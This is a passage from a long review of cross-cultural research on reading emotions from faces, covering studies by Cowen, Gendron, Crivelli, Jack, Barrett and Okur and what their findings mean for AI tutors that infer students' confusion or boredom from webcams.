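Alan Cowen, the senior researcher on the Brooks project, has led two studies that come closer to how people use expressions in daily life. In the first, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (*Nature*, 2021), Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to label sixteen kinds of expression in millions of videos from 144 countries, and compared the situations in which each one occurred. The same expressions tended to occur in similar social contexts around the world. This method doesn't need raters in each country, but it measures when people make an expression and doesn't record what they felt.

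In the second study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of things like births, accidents and practical jokes. After each video, viewers chose what they had felt from 34 emotions and rated how intense it was. Most viewers were in North America and Europe. Only 61 were Japanese, although each watched about 274 videos.

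Cowen and colleagues then built models that predicted people's average feelings about a video from their average facial reaction to it. The predictions correlated with reported feelings at 0.80 within Japan and 0.70 within the United States. When they applied the American model to Japanese faces, the correlation was only 0.01. When they applied the Japanese model to American faces, it was 0.54.

They suspected that the two groups were making the same movements at different strengths, so they rescaled the faces. For each of 102 measurements, they subtracted the country's average and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. For example, suppose smile scores average 10 in Japan with a standard deviation of 5, and 30 in the United States with a standard deviation of 15. A Japanese score of 20 and an American score of 60 both become 2, so they count as equally strong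 smiles. After this correction, the American model's correlation on Japanese faces rose from 0.01 to 0.67. The researchers calculated that the share of expressions' meaning common to both countries rose from 16% to 81%.

This study is the best evidence for the shared view because it separates how strongly people express an emotion from what the expression means, and it found that most of the difference was in strength. It also agrees with the survey of 32 countries, in which people differed over how much emotion they ought to show. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. But Japanese viewers moved their brows, upper eyelids and lips more when showing interest, so a tutor couldn't simply treat every Japanese expression as stronger than it looks.

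Two features of the study limit what it can show about an individual student. Cowen and colleagues told viewers to use their faces expressively, because people in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. A tutor would encounter that suppression. The high correlations also describe averages over many viewers. From one person's recording, the models predicted the average feeling about a video with a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers matched each viewer's face with that same viewer's reported feelings, about 70% of what the face could explain was specific to the individual. The part specific to a culture was much smaller, at 6% in their text and 11% in a figure caption.

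### Whose categories, and whose company

The face-labelling network that Cowen and colleagues used in 2024 learned from English speakers in India, and the people who rated the recordings by hand were in the United States. Brooks and colleagues make a similar complaint about the earlier large studies, including the one in *Nature*. The software in those studies had learned from raters in a single culture, and the researchers had to discard many of its outputs because the raters' perceptual biases had affected them. Such software gives the same movement the same name in Lagos and in Seoul. If it labels a movement "triumph" in both places, that is evidence that people in both make the movement, but not that they would both call it triumph.

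Cowen and colleagues have a partial answer. They mainly found that faces predict at least twelve kinds of reported feeling, and the Japanese viewers reported their feelings in Japanese. They rightly argue that adding Japanese labels for the faces could reveal further kinds but couldn't remove any of the twelve. This leaves open how much isn't shared, because expressions that only Japanese raters would notice never entered the data. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the study to detect convergence and that another design might have found more divergence. The six-country study answers the objection better because its network learned each country's ratings separately, although the researchers still chose the list of 48 states.

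Brooks, Cowen and several of their co-authors work for Hume AI, a company that sells expression recognition and benefits if expressions mean much the same in every market. Others on the 2024 paper are at Google. Brooks and colleagues have published summary data and code, so readers can check some of the work, but the raw images are available only on request and for non-commercial use. To their credit, the researchers published the unfavourable figures of 0.01 and 0.14. More important, Sneddon and colleagues, and Elfenbein and Ambady, had found the same general pattern of agreement with local variation years earlier, using quite different methods. But the specific claim that rescaling removes most of the gap between Japan and the West depends on Cowen's group and on 61 Japanese viewers.

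### What the shared view predicts for a tutor

If this view is right, a tutor that learned from one group of students will read another group somewhat less accurately, but developers can recover much of the loss. They could record how much students in the new group usually move their faces and rescale each measurement separately, or let the tutor learn each student's normal range over the first few sessions. For dialects, they would add examples from the new group, labelled by its members. Judging by Cowen's numbers, the remaining loss would be like the American model's drop from 0.80 to 0.67 on Japanese faces, for averages over many people. Without the correction, the tutor could lose nearly all its accuracy.

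Rescaling corrects the strength of an expression but can't recover one that a student has replaced, as Ayu did with her smile. Supporters of the shared view can accept this because they have always treated masking as a display rule. Their view would lose support if a model still failed on a new group after its developers had adjusted for strength and added local examples, or if observers in that group regularly gave the same unmasked movement a different meaning.

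## The case that the meaning of a face depends on culture and context

Critics of the shared view claim that cultures differ in what they take a face to mean. They also claim that a face is weak evidence of feeling in any culture, including the observer's own. Readers often confuse these claims, but either could be true without the other. People everywhere might call a scowl angry and usually be wrong about the person scowling. Or each culture might have its own expression that its members make whenever they are angry. A tutor's developers need to know which problem they have, because local training data could correct a cultural difference in meaning but couldn't strengthen a weak link between faces and feelings.

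### Sorting photographs without emotion words

*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) tested how much agreement about faces depends on researchers supplying emotion words. The participants were Himba, herders in north-western Namibia who have little contact with outsiders, and visitors to a science museum in Boston. Each participant received 36 photographs of six African Americans, who had each posed anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Half the participants grouped the photographs by the emotion the people seemed to feel, without being given any emotion words. The other half did the same task after hearing the six emotion words, and the researchers repeated the words after every six photographs.

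If people everywhere see anger in a scowl, both groups should have made much the same six piles without hearing any words. The Americans' piles broadly followed that pattern, but the Himba's did not. Hearing the words brought both groups' piles closer to it, though large differences remained. The Americans used an average of 4.45 emotion words, such as "sadness", to name their piles, while the Himba used 0.81.

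Sorting photographs may be an odd request for people who seldom handle them, and some Himba participants began by grouping pictures of the same person. Hearing the six words may have helped partly by making the task clearer. An earlier study, with the same interpreter Gendron and colleagues used, found contrary evidence, concluding that Himba and British listeners recognise emotions in each other's wordless sounds. But two studies in northern Tanzania, reported in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), had results similar to Gendron and colleagues' and found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

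A low score on a task that asks people to name emotions from faces doesn't always mean that they see less in a face. Wnuk and Wodowski (2024), in *Culture shapes how we describe facial expressions*, showed short clips of emotional faces to Polish speakers in Warsaw and to Maniq speakers, hunter-gatherers in southern Thailand, and asked what each person in the clips felt. The Poles gave the expected word 78% of the time and the Maniq 27%. About half of the Maniq answers described actions, compared with 6% of the Polish ones.

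The researchers also showed single movements, such as knitted eyebrows, and asked what the person was doing. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen answers to a clip were the same. The Maniq agreed with one another more than the Poles did, because the Maniq language has many specialised verbs for facial movements. The Maniq may therefore observe faces closely without usually describing them in terms of feelings. Software that accepts only emotion labels would poorly serve an annotator who describes faces by their movements.

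### The gasping face in the Trobriand Islands

The Himba study mainly found that an expected pattern was missing, while a study in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea found a different meaning in its place. For *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) showed 72 young people aged 9 to 15 an array of six faces. Half had to point to the person who felt a given emotion, and the others to the person with a given social motive, such as wanting to threaten someone. The table gives the share who chose the face that Western research predicts.

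| Face | Expected emotion | Chose this face | Expected motive | Chose this face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Happiness | 100% | Social invitation | 67% |
| Pouting | Sadness | 53% | Seeking help or protection | 17% |
| Gasping | Fear | 39% | Submission | 11% |
| Nose-scrunching | Disgust | 22% | Rejection | 56% |
| Scowling | Anger | 6% | Threat | 6% |

Western observers usually see fear in the gasping face, which has wide eyes and an open mouth. Among the Trobrianders, 56% chose it for "anger" and 69% chose it for "threat". The researchers hadn't expected this, so they ran a second study with 58 other Trobriand teenagers and 58 teenagers in Madrid. Participants chose one of four faces to match a story in which someone is about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% the scowl. In Madrid, the scowl was the most common choice, at 47%.

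The researchers asked participants to find the attacker among four faces. Discover's *Are Facial Expressions Universal?* instead describes them showing the gasping face and asking what the man would do next. The difference matters a little, because someone can choose the gasping face as the best match of the four without believing that a gasping person is always dangerous. In the first study, the gasping face was also the Trobrianders' most common choice for fear.

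The evidence is also limited because the studies used still photographs of white faces and the participants were adolescents. But the result held in both studies, which used different tasks, and in the second it held on two distant islands. It also fits observations of wide-eyed threat displays elsewhere, including the Māori haka. This is stronger evidence against the shared view than a low recognition score, which could come from a confusing task. Rescaling for the strength of an expression made the American model work on Japanese faces, but it can't correct for a movement that local people take to mean something else.

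### Recovering the face an observer expects

In all these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand which faces to show. If Trobrianders or East Asians expect a different angry face, it may not have been among the photographs. Rachael Jack, a psychologist in Glasgow, and her colleagues avoid this by generating movements at random and letting each observer's answers reveal the expected face. The method is called reverse correlation, and Gosetti and Jack (2026), in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, describe it for designers of virtual characters. For expressions, it works like this:

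1. The program has a three-dimensional face that can perform each action unit separately. On each trial it picks a few units at random and varies how they unfold over time, so most of the resulting faces are ones no theory would propose.
2. The observer watches the animation and chooses the emotion it shows, or says that none fits. They also rate how strong the emotion looks.
3. After thousands of trials, the researchers check, for each action unit, whether it appeared more often than usual when the observer gave a particular answer.
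4. The units that pass this test, with their timing, make up that observer's template for the emotion. The researchers then show the template to new people from the same culture, to see whether they recognise it.

Suppose an observer watches 4,800 animations, and the brow lowers in 1,600 of them, or a third. The observer calls 600 of the animations angry, and the brow lowers in 450 of those, or three-quarters. Because brow lowering is more common in the animations called angry than in the full set, it is part of what this observer sees as an angry face. If the cheeks rise in a third of all the animations and also in a third of those called angry, cheek raising is not part of it.

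In *Facial expressions of emotion are not culturally universal*, Jack, Garrod and colleagues (2012) used the method with fifteen Western and fifteen East Asian observers, who each judged 4,800 animations. The Western templates fell into six distinct groups, one for each basic emotion, while the East Asian templates overlapped considerably, especially for surprise, fear, disgust and anger. East Asian observers also relied more on early movements of the eyes to judge how strong an emotion was.

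Random movement removes the researchers' assumptions about faces but not about emotions, because observers still chose from the six usual words. The East Asian templates might overlap because those words divide up emotions in a way that suits English speakers. Jack's group later modelled more than sixty emotions, and the results were less stark. Gosetti and Jack report four patterns of movement common to both cultures, which mostly convey whether a feeling is pleasant and how aroused the person is. Each culture adds "accents" to these patterns. For delight, both groups expect a smile and raised cheeks, but Westerners also expect raised eyebrows and a gaping mouth. For rage, both expect a wrinkled nose and bared teeth, but East Asians also expect a gaping mouth and Westerners a scowl.

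Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *East Asian Young and Older Adult Perceptions of Emotional Faces*, found something similar with real faces. They had 44 Taiwanese adults rate 628 photographs of Taiwanese people. The raters perceived three broad groups: happy faces, fearful and surprised faces, and a third group that combined sad, angry and disgusted faces. Commercial software separated six emotions in the same photographs, but many of the people photographed were following written instructions for which action units to produce, so the software was partly detecting how well they did so. The study had no Western raters, and the instructions for fear and surprise share five action units, so some blending might occur in any culture.

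This work is closer to the view that faces have shared meanings across cultures than the debate suggests. Gendron wrote in 2018 that people across cultures may interpret faces in terms of pleasure and displeasure, while specific concepts such as fear may vary. Sneddon's viewers in four countries also agreed about pleasure and displeasure, so the dispute is mainly about finer distinctions.

### How often an angry person scowls

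All these studies concern observers. None measured whether the people in the pictures felt anything, and most of those people were posing. Testing the second claim, that a face is weak evidence of feeling, requires studies that measure a person's feeling and their face at the same time.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed about a thousand studies and estimated that people scowl roughly 30% of the time when they are angry. The rest of the time they make other expressions or no noticeable one. The review also concludes that the same facial movement accompanies different emotions, and that researchers have done too little to document the effects of culture and context.

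*What's Not Written on Your Face*, a summary for people who build AI, reports that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time. This is different from how often angry people scowl, and it is more useful to a tutor, which sees the scowl and has to guess the feeling. It depends on how often people are angry and how often they scowl for other reasons. Suppose students are angry in 5 of every 100 moments, scowl in 30% of those, and scowl from concentration in 10% of the other 95. That gives 1.5 angry scowls and 9.5 others, so a tutor that treated every scowl as anger would be right about 14% of the time. If students scowled in only 2% of the other moments, it would be right 44% of the time. These rates are invented, but students do concentrate much more often than they get angry.

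Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in Their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of six emotions in three meta-analyses. In studies that looked for the full predicted expression, it accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised the figure to 23%. In the third analysis, the strength of people's reported feelings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the strength of the predicted expression, so differences in expression accounted for only about 9% of the differences in reported feeling. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

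These averages come mostly from laboratories, where emotions are often mild, and the studies varied widely. Self-reports are also imperfect, but they remain the best available check because nobody else has access to the feeling.

Posed faces also vary when the people posing have a situation in mind. *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements*, from Northeastern Global News, describes a 2021 study in which Barrett and colleagues used photographs of professional actors portraying detailed scenarios. The actors conveyed anger by scowling, frowning or laughing, and a scowl sometimes conveyed concentration. Actors show what they think will communicate an emotion, so the study can't measure how often people express emotions in these ways in daily life. It does undermine the idea that skilled performers agree on one standard face for each emotion.

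Critics conclude that observers rely heavily on the situation to read a face. When Serena Williams beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open, a photographer caught an expression that is easily mistaken for distress without the rest of the picture. But *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* (2026) found a limit to the influence of context. It revisits the Kuleshov effect, named after a Soviet film-maker who is said to have made one blank face seem hungry or grieving by changing the shot beside it. Participants saw neutral faces in positive, neutral or negative contexts. The context changed how pleasant or unpleasant a face seemed, but had no detectable effect on which emotion they named.

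### Faces as signals to other people

If facial expressions often fail to match feelings, they may serve some other purpose. Fridlund, who also challenged the usual account of the Japanese students' smiles, argues that people make faces to influence one another. In this view, which he calls behavioural ecology, a pout is a way to get help, and it can work whether the person is hurt, flirting, currying favour or running a con. People can have feelings while they make a face, but the face needn't show those feelings.

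Fridlund tested whether smiling depends on social context in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (1991). Participants watched a pleasant film alone, alone but believing a friend was watching it elsewhere, or with the friend beside them. They smiled more as the situation became more social, even when the company was only imagined, and their reported happiness didn't explain the increase. A student who thinks of a tutor as company might therefore smile at it more than at a textbook without enjoying the lesson more.

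*AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) gives a more recent example. In 2020, a subsidiary of the camera maker Canon fitted its Beijing office with doors that opened when someone grinned. The doors may have detected grins accurately, but employees who wanted to get in had a reason to grin whatever they felt. Students would have similar reasons to control their expressions if they learned that a smile brought harder questions or made a tutor stop offering encouragement.

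The Trobriand study doesn't fully support Fridlund's account, though. Participants matched smiling, pouting and gasping faces to the expected emotion more often than to the expected motive, and did the reverse only for the nose-scrunching face. Crivelli and colleagues point out that people can respond to a signal without being able to name it, so the theory doesn't strictly require observers to describe faces in terms of motives. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test by asking people questions.

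### How defenders reply

Defenders of the shared view reply that posed photographs are a poor test, because a real expression unfolds over a second or more while the face, voice and posture change together. KU News' *Babies rarely see exaggerated facial expressions used in emotion research* gives another reason to distrust the standard pictures, since people evidently don't grow up among such faces. By this argument, the critics have shown that six still poses are unreliable, and the 28 patterns that Brooks and colleagues found are a fairer sample of what faces can convey. Lindquist et al. (2022) describe the wider case for shared emotions, which draws on common human biology as well as evidence such as the worldwide video study by Cowen's group.

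Richer material probably carries more information, but movement alone doesn't remove the cultural gap. The Maniq saw moving clips and still gave the expected word only 27% of the time. The clips were posed, though, so natural behaviour might have helped.

A second reply is that large studies find much higher correlations between faces and feelings than 0.30. Cowen and colleagues found them, but only when they averaged over many viewers. Their correlations from one person's recording were no higher than the critics' figure, so the two camps agree here more than their conclusions suggest. Averaging reveals a shared tendency by cancelling out individual habits and accidents, but a tutor has only one student to read.

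Ekman's followers can also say that display rules hide many expressions, so a missing scowl doesn't count against the theory. This is sometimes true, as Matsumoto and Kupperbusch's experiment suggests. But if any mismatch can be explained as a hidden expression, no mismatch could be evidence against the theory, so its defenders need independent evidence that the person was suppressing something.

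Machine learning has not settled the dispute either, according to a November 2026 analysis on Northeastern Global News, the news site of Barrett's university. The analysis originates with Barrett and presents her side of the debate. It cites emotion software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. The percentages add up to 100 because the software had to divide the face among the categories on its list. A system that starts with such categories can become very good at sorting pictures into them without providing evidence that feelings come in those categories.

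Some observers think each side is arguing against an oversimplified version of the other's view. The forum post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* proposes that people have both innate behaviours controlled by older parts of the brain, as Ekman's side holds, and learned emotion concepts in the cortex, as Barrett's side holds. Ekman's side could then be right about a shared tendency to grimace, and Barrett's about a learned idea of what counts as disgust or embarrassment. This fits the mix of agreement and variation in the experiments, but it doesn't make an individual student's face any easier to interpret.

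### What the critics' view predicts for a tutor

If the critics are right about culture, a tutor trained in one country and sold in another will make large errors, some of them consistent. For example, it might label a facial movement as fear every time, when local observers see it as a threat. Labels from local annotators should reduce such errors, and Jack's group has encouraging evidence from virtual characters. When the researchers replaced a character's standard expressions with ones modelled on East Asian observers' templates, East Asian participants recognised its emotions more accurately.

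Because facial expressions are only weakly linked to feelings, local labels won't remove all of a tutor's errors. Even if every student and annotator behind the training data came from Ayu's town, the tutor could learn to agree with the annotators almost perfectly and still be wrong about Ayu, because the annotators would be wrong about her too. More faces would give the software a more precise estimate of the average relationship between expressions and feelings, but if that relationship is weak, the estimate would still be a poor guide to one student.

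Developers could test this by asking students what they felt, then scoring the tutor against both the annotators' labels and the students' own reports. As the training data became more diverse, the critics would expect the score against the labels to rise in the groups the data had previously left out, and the score against the students' reports to level off well below it. The figures of 13%, 23% and 0.30 are for emotions such as anger and disgust, so they can't be used to predict where the second score would level off for confused or bored students.

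## Whether people read confusion, boredom and interest alike across cultures

A student working through algebra is more likely to be confused, bored or interested than angry or afraid. The initial evidence favors the view that people express these learning-related states alike across cultures. In their six-country project, Brooks and colleagues judged expressions of boredom, concentration, confusion and interest to be widely shared. Every copied face came from someone sitting at a computer, which the researchers count as a limitation, but this makes the findings more relevant to webcam tutors.

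However, their participants copied and rated expressions that were clear enough to copy. Students' expressions in lessons are often much fainter, and researchers who have tested these states more closely have found less agreement.

### Forty observers and 2,400 random faces

*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* (Snoek, Jack and colleagues, 2023) collects five published descriptions of how people look when they are bored, confused, interested or thinking. Each lists the action units for at least two of these states. One is based on students using AutoTutor, an early tutoring program that taught by conversation.

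The researchers tested the descriptions using answers from twenty Europeans and twenty Chinese people who had lived in Britain for at most three months. Each had watched 2,400 animated faces making random movements, the same kind of material Jack's group uses to recover observers' templates. After each clip, they chose bored, confused, interested, thinking or "other" in their own language.

The researchers then turned each description into a rule that makes a prediction for every clip. The rule treats each action unit as an axis. If a description says that a confused person lowers the brow (unit 4) and tightens the eyelids (unit 7), the rule represents confusion as an arrow with a value of 1 on those two axes and 0 on the others. It also represents each clip as an arrow, with the strength of each movement as its values. It then scores how closely the two arrows point in the same direction,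 with 1 as a perfect match. A clip with unit 4 at 0.8, unit 7 at 0.6 and nothing else scores 0.99. If the same face also smiles at full strength (unit 12 at 1), the score falls to 0.70. The rule does this for every state in the description and converts the scores into probabilities.

The researchers graded each rule by its area under the curve. For confusion, this is the chance that the rule gives a higher score to a clip the observer called confused than to one the observer called something else. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect rule gets 1.

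Four of the five descriptions predicted people's answers better than chance. On average, they predicted the Europeans' answers better than the Chinese observers'. The researchers then removed action units from the descriptions one at a time, separately for each group. If removing a unit made the predictions worse, they added that unit to all the descriptions for that group, and if removing it improved the predictions, they dropped it. They tested the revised descriptions on clips and people they had held back. The gap was no longer significant for bored, interested and thinking, but the revised descriptions of "confused" still predicted the Europeans' answers better, by 1.40 standard deviations.

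That is a very large difference, but the reported statistics imply that the final test compared only twelve people, six from each group. With groups that small, a gap has to reach about 1.3 standard deviations to count as significant. The gap for confusion only just did, and the researchers could easily have missed sizeable gaps for the other three states. Chance could also explain the confusion result, because four such tests produce at least one significant difference nearly one time in five even when no real differences exist. The original bias towards European readings is better supported. The same researchers tested descriptions of the six basic emotions on eighty people. Those descriptions also fitted Western observers better for disgust, fear and surprise, although they fitted East Asian observers better for happiness.

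Observers from the same culture also disagreed about the same facial movements, so no rule based only on the movements can match every observer's judgments. Snoek and colleagues estimated that the best possible rule would average a score of 0.88 for the basic emotions, while the published descriptions averaged 0.68. Culture is therefore one source of disagreement about faces, alongside large variation between individuals.

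The observers chose "other" for only about 13% of the clips, although a computer had assembled the movements at random, so people readily see a state of mind in a face that isn't expressing one. The experiment measured how people read faces, so it can't show how students look when they are confused. Each group also saw only faces of its own ethnicity, so the results don't show how a European would read a Chinese student's face.

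### Looking doubtful in English and Mandarin

Jack's laboratory found more agreement in a related experiment published in October 2026. In *Dynamic facial movements shape how confident speakers appear*, Nölle, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 22 British and 22 Chinese participants 1,800 clips of animated speakers. In each clip, the speaker made one to four random upper-face movements while answering "yes" or "no" to a question, such as whether someone would make a good leader. Participants rated each answer from very doubtful to very confident.

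The researchers identified each participant's cues separately, then counted how many people relied on each cue. A lowered brow suggested doubt to 18 of 21 British participants and 14 of 17 Chinese participants. Tightened eyelids suggested doubt to 19 British and 14 Chinese participants. Raised brows and closed eyes suggested confidence to both groups. As the doubtful movements became stronger, the share of answers that participants judged confident fell from 61% to 22% in the British group and from 47% to 21% in the Chinese group.

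The clearest difference was in how people read widened eyes. Ten of 21 Chinese participants read them as confidence. In the British group, five people read them as confidence and eight as doubt.

The researchers excluded participants whose set of cues for doubt failed a check against the rest of their group, which reduced the British group from 22 to 21 and the Chinese group from 22 to 17. The counts therefore make the Chinese group look more uniform than it was. But even if all five excluded Chinese participants had read a lowered brow differently, 14 of 22 would still be a majority.

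The lowered brow and tightened eyelids are also the usual signs of confusion, so they probably suggest some kind of uncertainty to people in both countries. But this doesn't show that they read confusion alike, because participants only had to place a speaker between doubtful and confident, whereas Snoek's observers had to tell confusion from thinking. The researchers also left out the lower face because it would have interfered with speech, so they couldn't test how a smile like Ayu's changes the way people read a doubtful brow.

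### Ten experts watch ten Turkish students

The most direct classroom evidence comes from a team at Intel working with Ryan Baker, an education researcher who helped develop a widely used method for observing students' emotions. The method's manual warned against using observers of a different nationality from the students. Okur, Aslan and colleagues considered the evidence for this warning insufficient and tested it in *Role of Socio-Cultural Differences in Labeling Students’ Affective States* (2018).

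The researchers recorded students aged 14 and 15 in an optional mathematics course at a city high school in Turkey. The students watched teaching videos and answered questions on laptops with cameras. Five Turkish and five American experts, all with degrees in psychology or educational psychology, then labelled the same 14 hours of recordings of ten students. They could choose "satisfied", "bored", "confused" or "can't decide". "Satisfied" covered everything from neutral to excited, and "confused" could include frustration.

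The experts could see and hear the student, watch a recording of the student's screen and consult the program's logs, so they had much more than a face to go on. The trainers explained the labels and gave examples, but they avoided rules such as "a fist on the cheek means boredom" because they wanted the experts to judge as teachers would.

To measure inter-rater agreement, Okur and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

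α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often the experts gave different labels to the same stretch of video. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if someone shuffled all their labels at random. Suppose two experts label 100 stretches and differ on 30, and shuffling would make them differ on 60. Alpha is then 1 − 30/60, or 0.5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

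The correction matters because some labels are much more common than others. If both experts call 90% of the stretches satisfied and the rest bored, randomly shuffled labels would still match on 82% of them, on average. Experts who agreed 82% of the time would therefore have an alpha of 0.

Okur's team calculated alpha for pairs of experts and averaged the results. They repeated the calculation with the three experts in each country who agreed best, in case one unusual expert had distorted the average.

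| Pair of experts | All five from each country | Best three from each country |
|---|---|---|
| Two Americans | 0.472 | 0.564 |
| Two Turkish experts | 0.585 | 0.626 |
| One American and one Turkish expert | 0.379 | 0.400 |

Researchers often describe values above 0.4 as moderate agreement. *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (Okur, Alyuz and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the paper, labels the 0.379 "Cross-all-10". That figure covers only the 25 pairs with one expert from each country, but the label makes it easy to mistake for the agreement among all ten experts, which was 0.452.

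The bottom row of the table shows that the American and Turkish experts agreed with each other less than the experts in either country agreed among themselves. If the Americans had been looking for the same things as the Turkish experts but judging less carefully, agreement between the groups should have fallen between the two within-country figures, at roughly 0.53 if alpha behaves like a correlation. The Americans therefore shared some way of judging these students that the Turkish experts did not, and adding more American experts would have made the American labels steadier without bringing them closer to the Turkish ones.

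Culture may not be the only cause. The American experts were in their thirties to sixties, and the Turkish experts were in their twenties and thirties. The two groups also trained in different places and languages. Okur and colleagues mention these differences and call for larger studies.

### Satisfied or bored

The two groups disagreed mainly about boredom. The table shows the share of time each group assigned to each label, by majority vote of its best three experts. The published figures are incomplete, so some values in the table come from subtraction or the counts in the test data.

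| Activity | Label | American experts | Turkish experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching videos | Satisfied | 49% | 18% |
| | Bored | 51% | 82% |
| | Confused | 0% | 0% |
| Answering questions | Satisfied | 60% | 38% |
| | Bored | 8% | 28% |
| | Confused | 32% | 34% |

Across both activities, the Turkish experts judged the students bored about half the time, and the American experts about a quarter of the time. A tutor trained on the American labels would often continue a lesson that Turkish experts thought was boring the student.

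The two groups' shares for confusion are almost the same. That is encouraging, but the groups could have seen confusion at different moments. Okur's team didn't report agreement separately for each state, so it's unclear whether this happened.

These results seem to conflict with the six-country project, where boredom was among the states that people read most consistently. The difference is probably due to how expressive the faces were. Experts from both countries remarked that the students were often close to neutral. An earlier study of 28 undergraduates using AutoTutor, described in *The Automatic Detection of Cognition Using EEG and Facial Expressions*, found that facial movements could distinguish confusion, pleasure and frustration from a neutral state, but not boredom. People in six countries may well agree about an obviously bored face, but when a student stares at a video with almost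 no expression, observers have to rely on what they know about students and lessons, which for the Turkish experts included their own schooling in Turkey.

The experts' choices may also have differed because of how they used the label "satisfied". It covered neutral students, so an American expert who saw no sign of trouble could choose it. Okur and colleagues suggest either that culture affects how people interpret nearly neutral faces or that the Americans missed signs of boredom. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

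### Detectors trained on each set of labels

The researchers next tested whether the labels affected software. They trained one set of detectors on the American labels and another on the Turkish labels, using the majority vote of each country's best three experts. Some detectors used 188 measurements from the camera, covering head movement, posture and facial expression. Others used 24 measurements from the program's logs, such as time spent on a question and number of hints. The researchers tested each detector on students who were not in its training data.

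The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often a detector is right when it identifies a state with the share of actual cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Activity and state | Camera, American labels | Camera, Turkish labels | Logs, American labels | Logs, Turkish labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, satisfied | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Videos, bored | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
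| Questions, satisfied | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Questions, confused | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The Turkish labels produced better scores for boredom and confusion, and the American labels for satisfaction. For the videos, the Turkish labels scored higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.65 with the camera and 0.80 to 0.58 with the logs. For the questions, the American labels scored slightly higher, by 0.53 to 0.51 with the camera and 0.74 to 0.70 with the logs. The researchers left boredom, the state on which the two groups differed most, out of the question detectors because the Americans had used that label too rarely to train on.

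The high scores for boredom are less impressive than they look, because 425 of the 519 stretches in the Turkish test data for the videos were labelled "bored". A program that always answered "bored" would find every bored stretch and be right 82% of the time, for an F1 score of 0.90. Both detectors trained on Turkish labels did worse.

The area under the curve is a fairer comparison because a detector can't score well just by guessing the most common label. The camera detectors scored 0.66 with Turkish labels and 0.62 with American ones, a small difference. The detectors that used logs scored 0.76 and 0.57, a clear advantage for the Turkish labels. The Turkish experts may have recognised boredom in the way students used the program. But every expert could see the logs while labelling, so the detectors may partly have learned which clues the Turkish experts relied on.

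On the questions, the camera detectors scored 0.53 with Turkish labels and 0.54 with American ones, barely better than guessing. The annotators' nationality made almost no difference because the camera measurements hardly distinguished confused students from satisfied ones under either set of labels. The ConfusionBench results suggest that software has improved since 2018, so the choice of labels might matter more to a newer system that can learn finer distinctions from a face.

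A better score doesn't show that the labels are correct. Okur's team tested each detector against labels from the same experts who had supplied its training labels, so a detector could score well by learning the experts' consistent mistakes. Nobody asked the students how they felt, and the researchers had no other independent evidence of boredom or confusion. The study is good evidence that the two groups of experts judged the same students differently, but weaker evidence that the Turkish experts were right.

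### The same photographs with different annotators

Annotators from different places also disagree when they judge only a photograph. Developers often use FER2013, a large collection of face pictures, to train facial expression recognition, and a later team replaced its labels with votes from ten new annotators. In *Effect of observer’s cultural background and masking condition of target face*, Nagata and Okajima (2024) asked 13 Japanese and four Chinese people to relabel 98 of these pictures, mostly of Western faces. Nagata and Okajima call the ten earlier annotators Western "for simplicity", so the contrast between East and West is less certain than it sounds.

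The two groups' most popular labels matched for about 75% of the pictures. The East Asian annotators tended to see surprise where the earlier annotators had seen fear. They were also more likely to see disgust in faces that the earlier group had called sad, but this appeared only when the researchers compared how the votes were split. A majority vote hides such differences. One picture had five votes for fear, four for surprise and one for happiness, but software trained on the majority label would learn only that it showed fear.

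The experiment shows that different groups of annotators can label the same pictures differently. Confusion and boredom weren't among the choices, so it can't show how annotators would have divided over those states. Okur's team also used majority votes, which may have hidden some of the experts' uncertainty about nearly neutral students.

High agreement within one team of annotators doesn't show that annotators from another culture would label the same students the same way. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (2025) describes a collection of student videos labelled for states such as enjoyment, confusion and fatigue. The annotators' agreement was 0.832 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. But the researchers had kept only the 93.5% of videos with consistent labels, and removing the hardest cases raises measured agreement. The American experts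 in the Turkish study also agreed moderately well with one another, yet the Turkish experts labelled the students differently.

### How confused students look

Observers can agree on what a face means and still be wrong if students in one country don't make that face when confused. Evidence on this is sparse. *A Comparison of the Experience of Confusion Among Filipino and American Learners* (Tabanao and Rodrigo, 2016) describes Filipino students who played a physics game for an hour in front of webcams. Observers in the room noted each student's state while software measured facial action units. The first analysis found no action unit linked with confusion, not even the lowered brow or tightened eyelids.

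This might mean that Filipino students show confusion differently, but the analysis was preliminary, and the observers recorded confusion only 6% of the time, so a weak link would be hard to detect. The labels also came from observers, who would have recorded a student's hidden confusion as something else.

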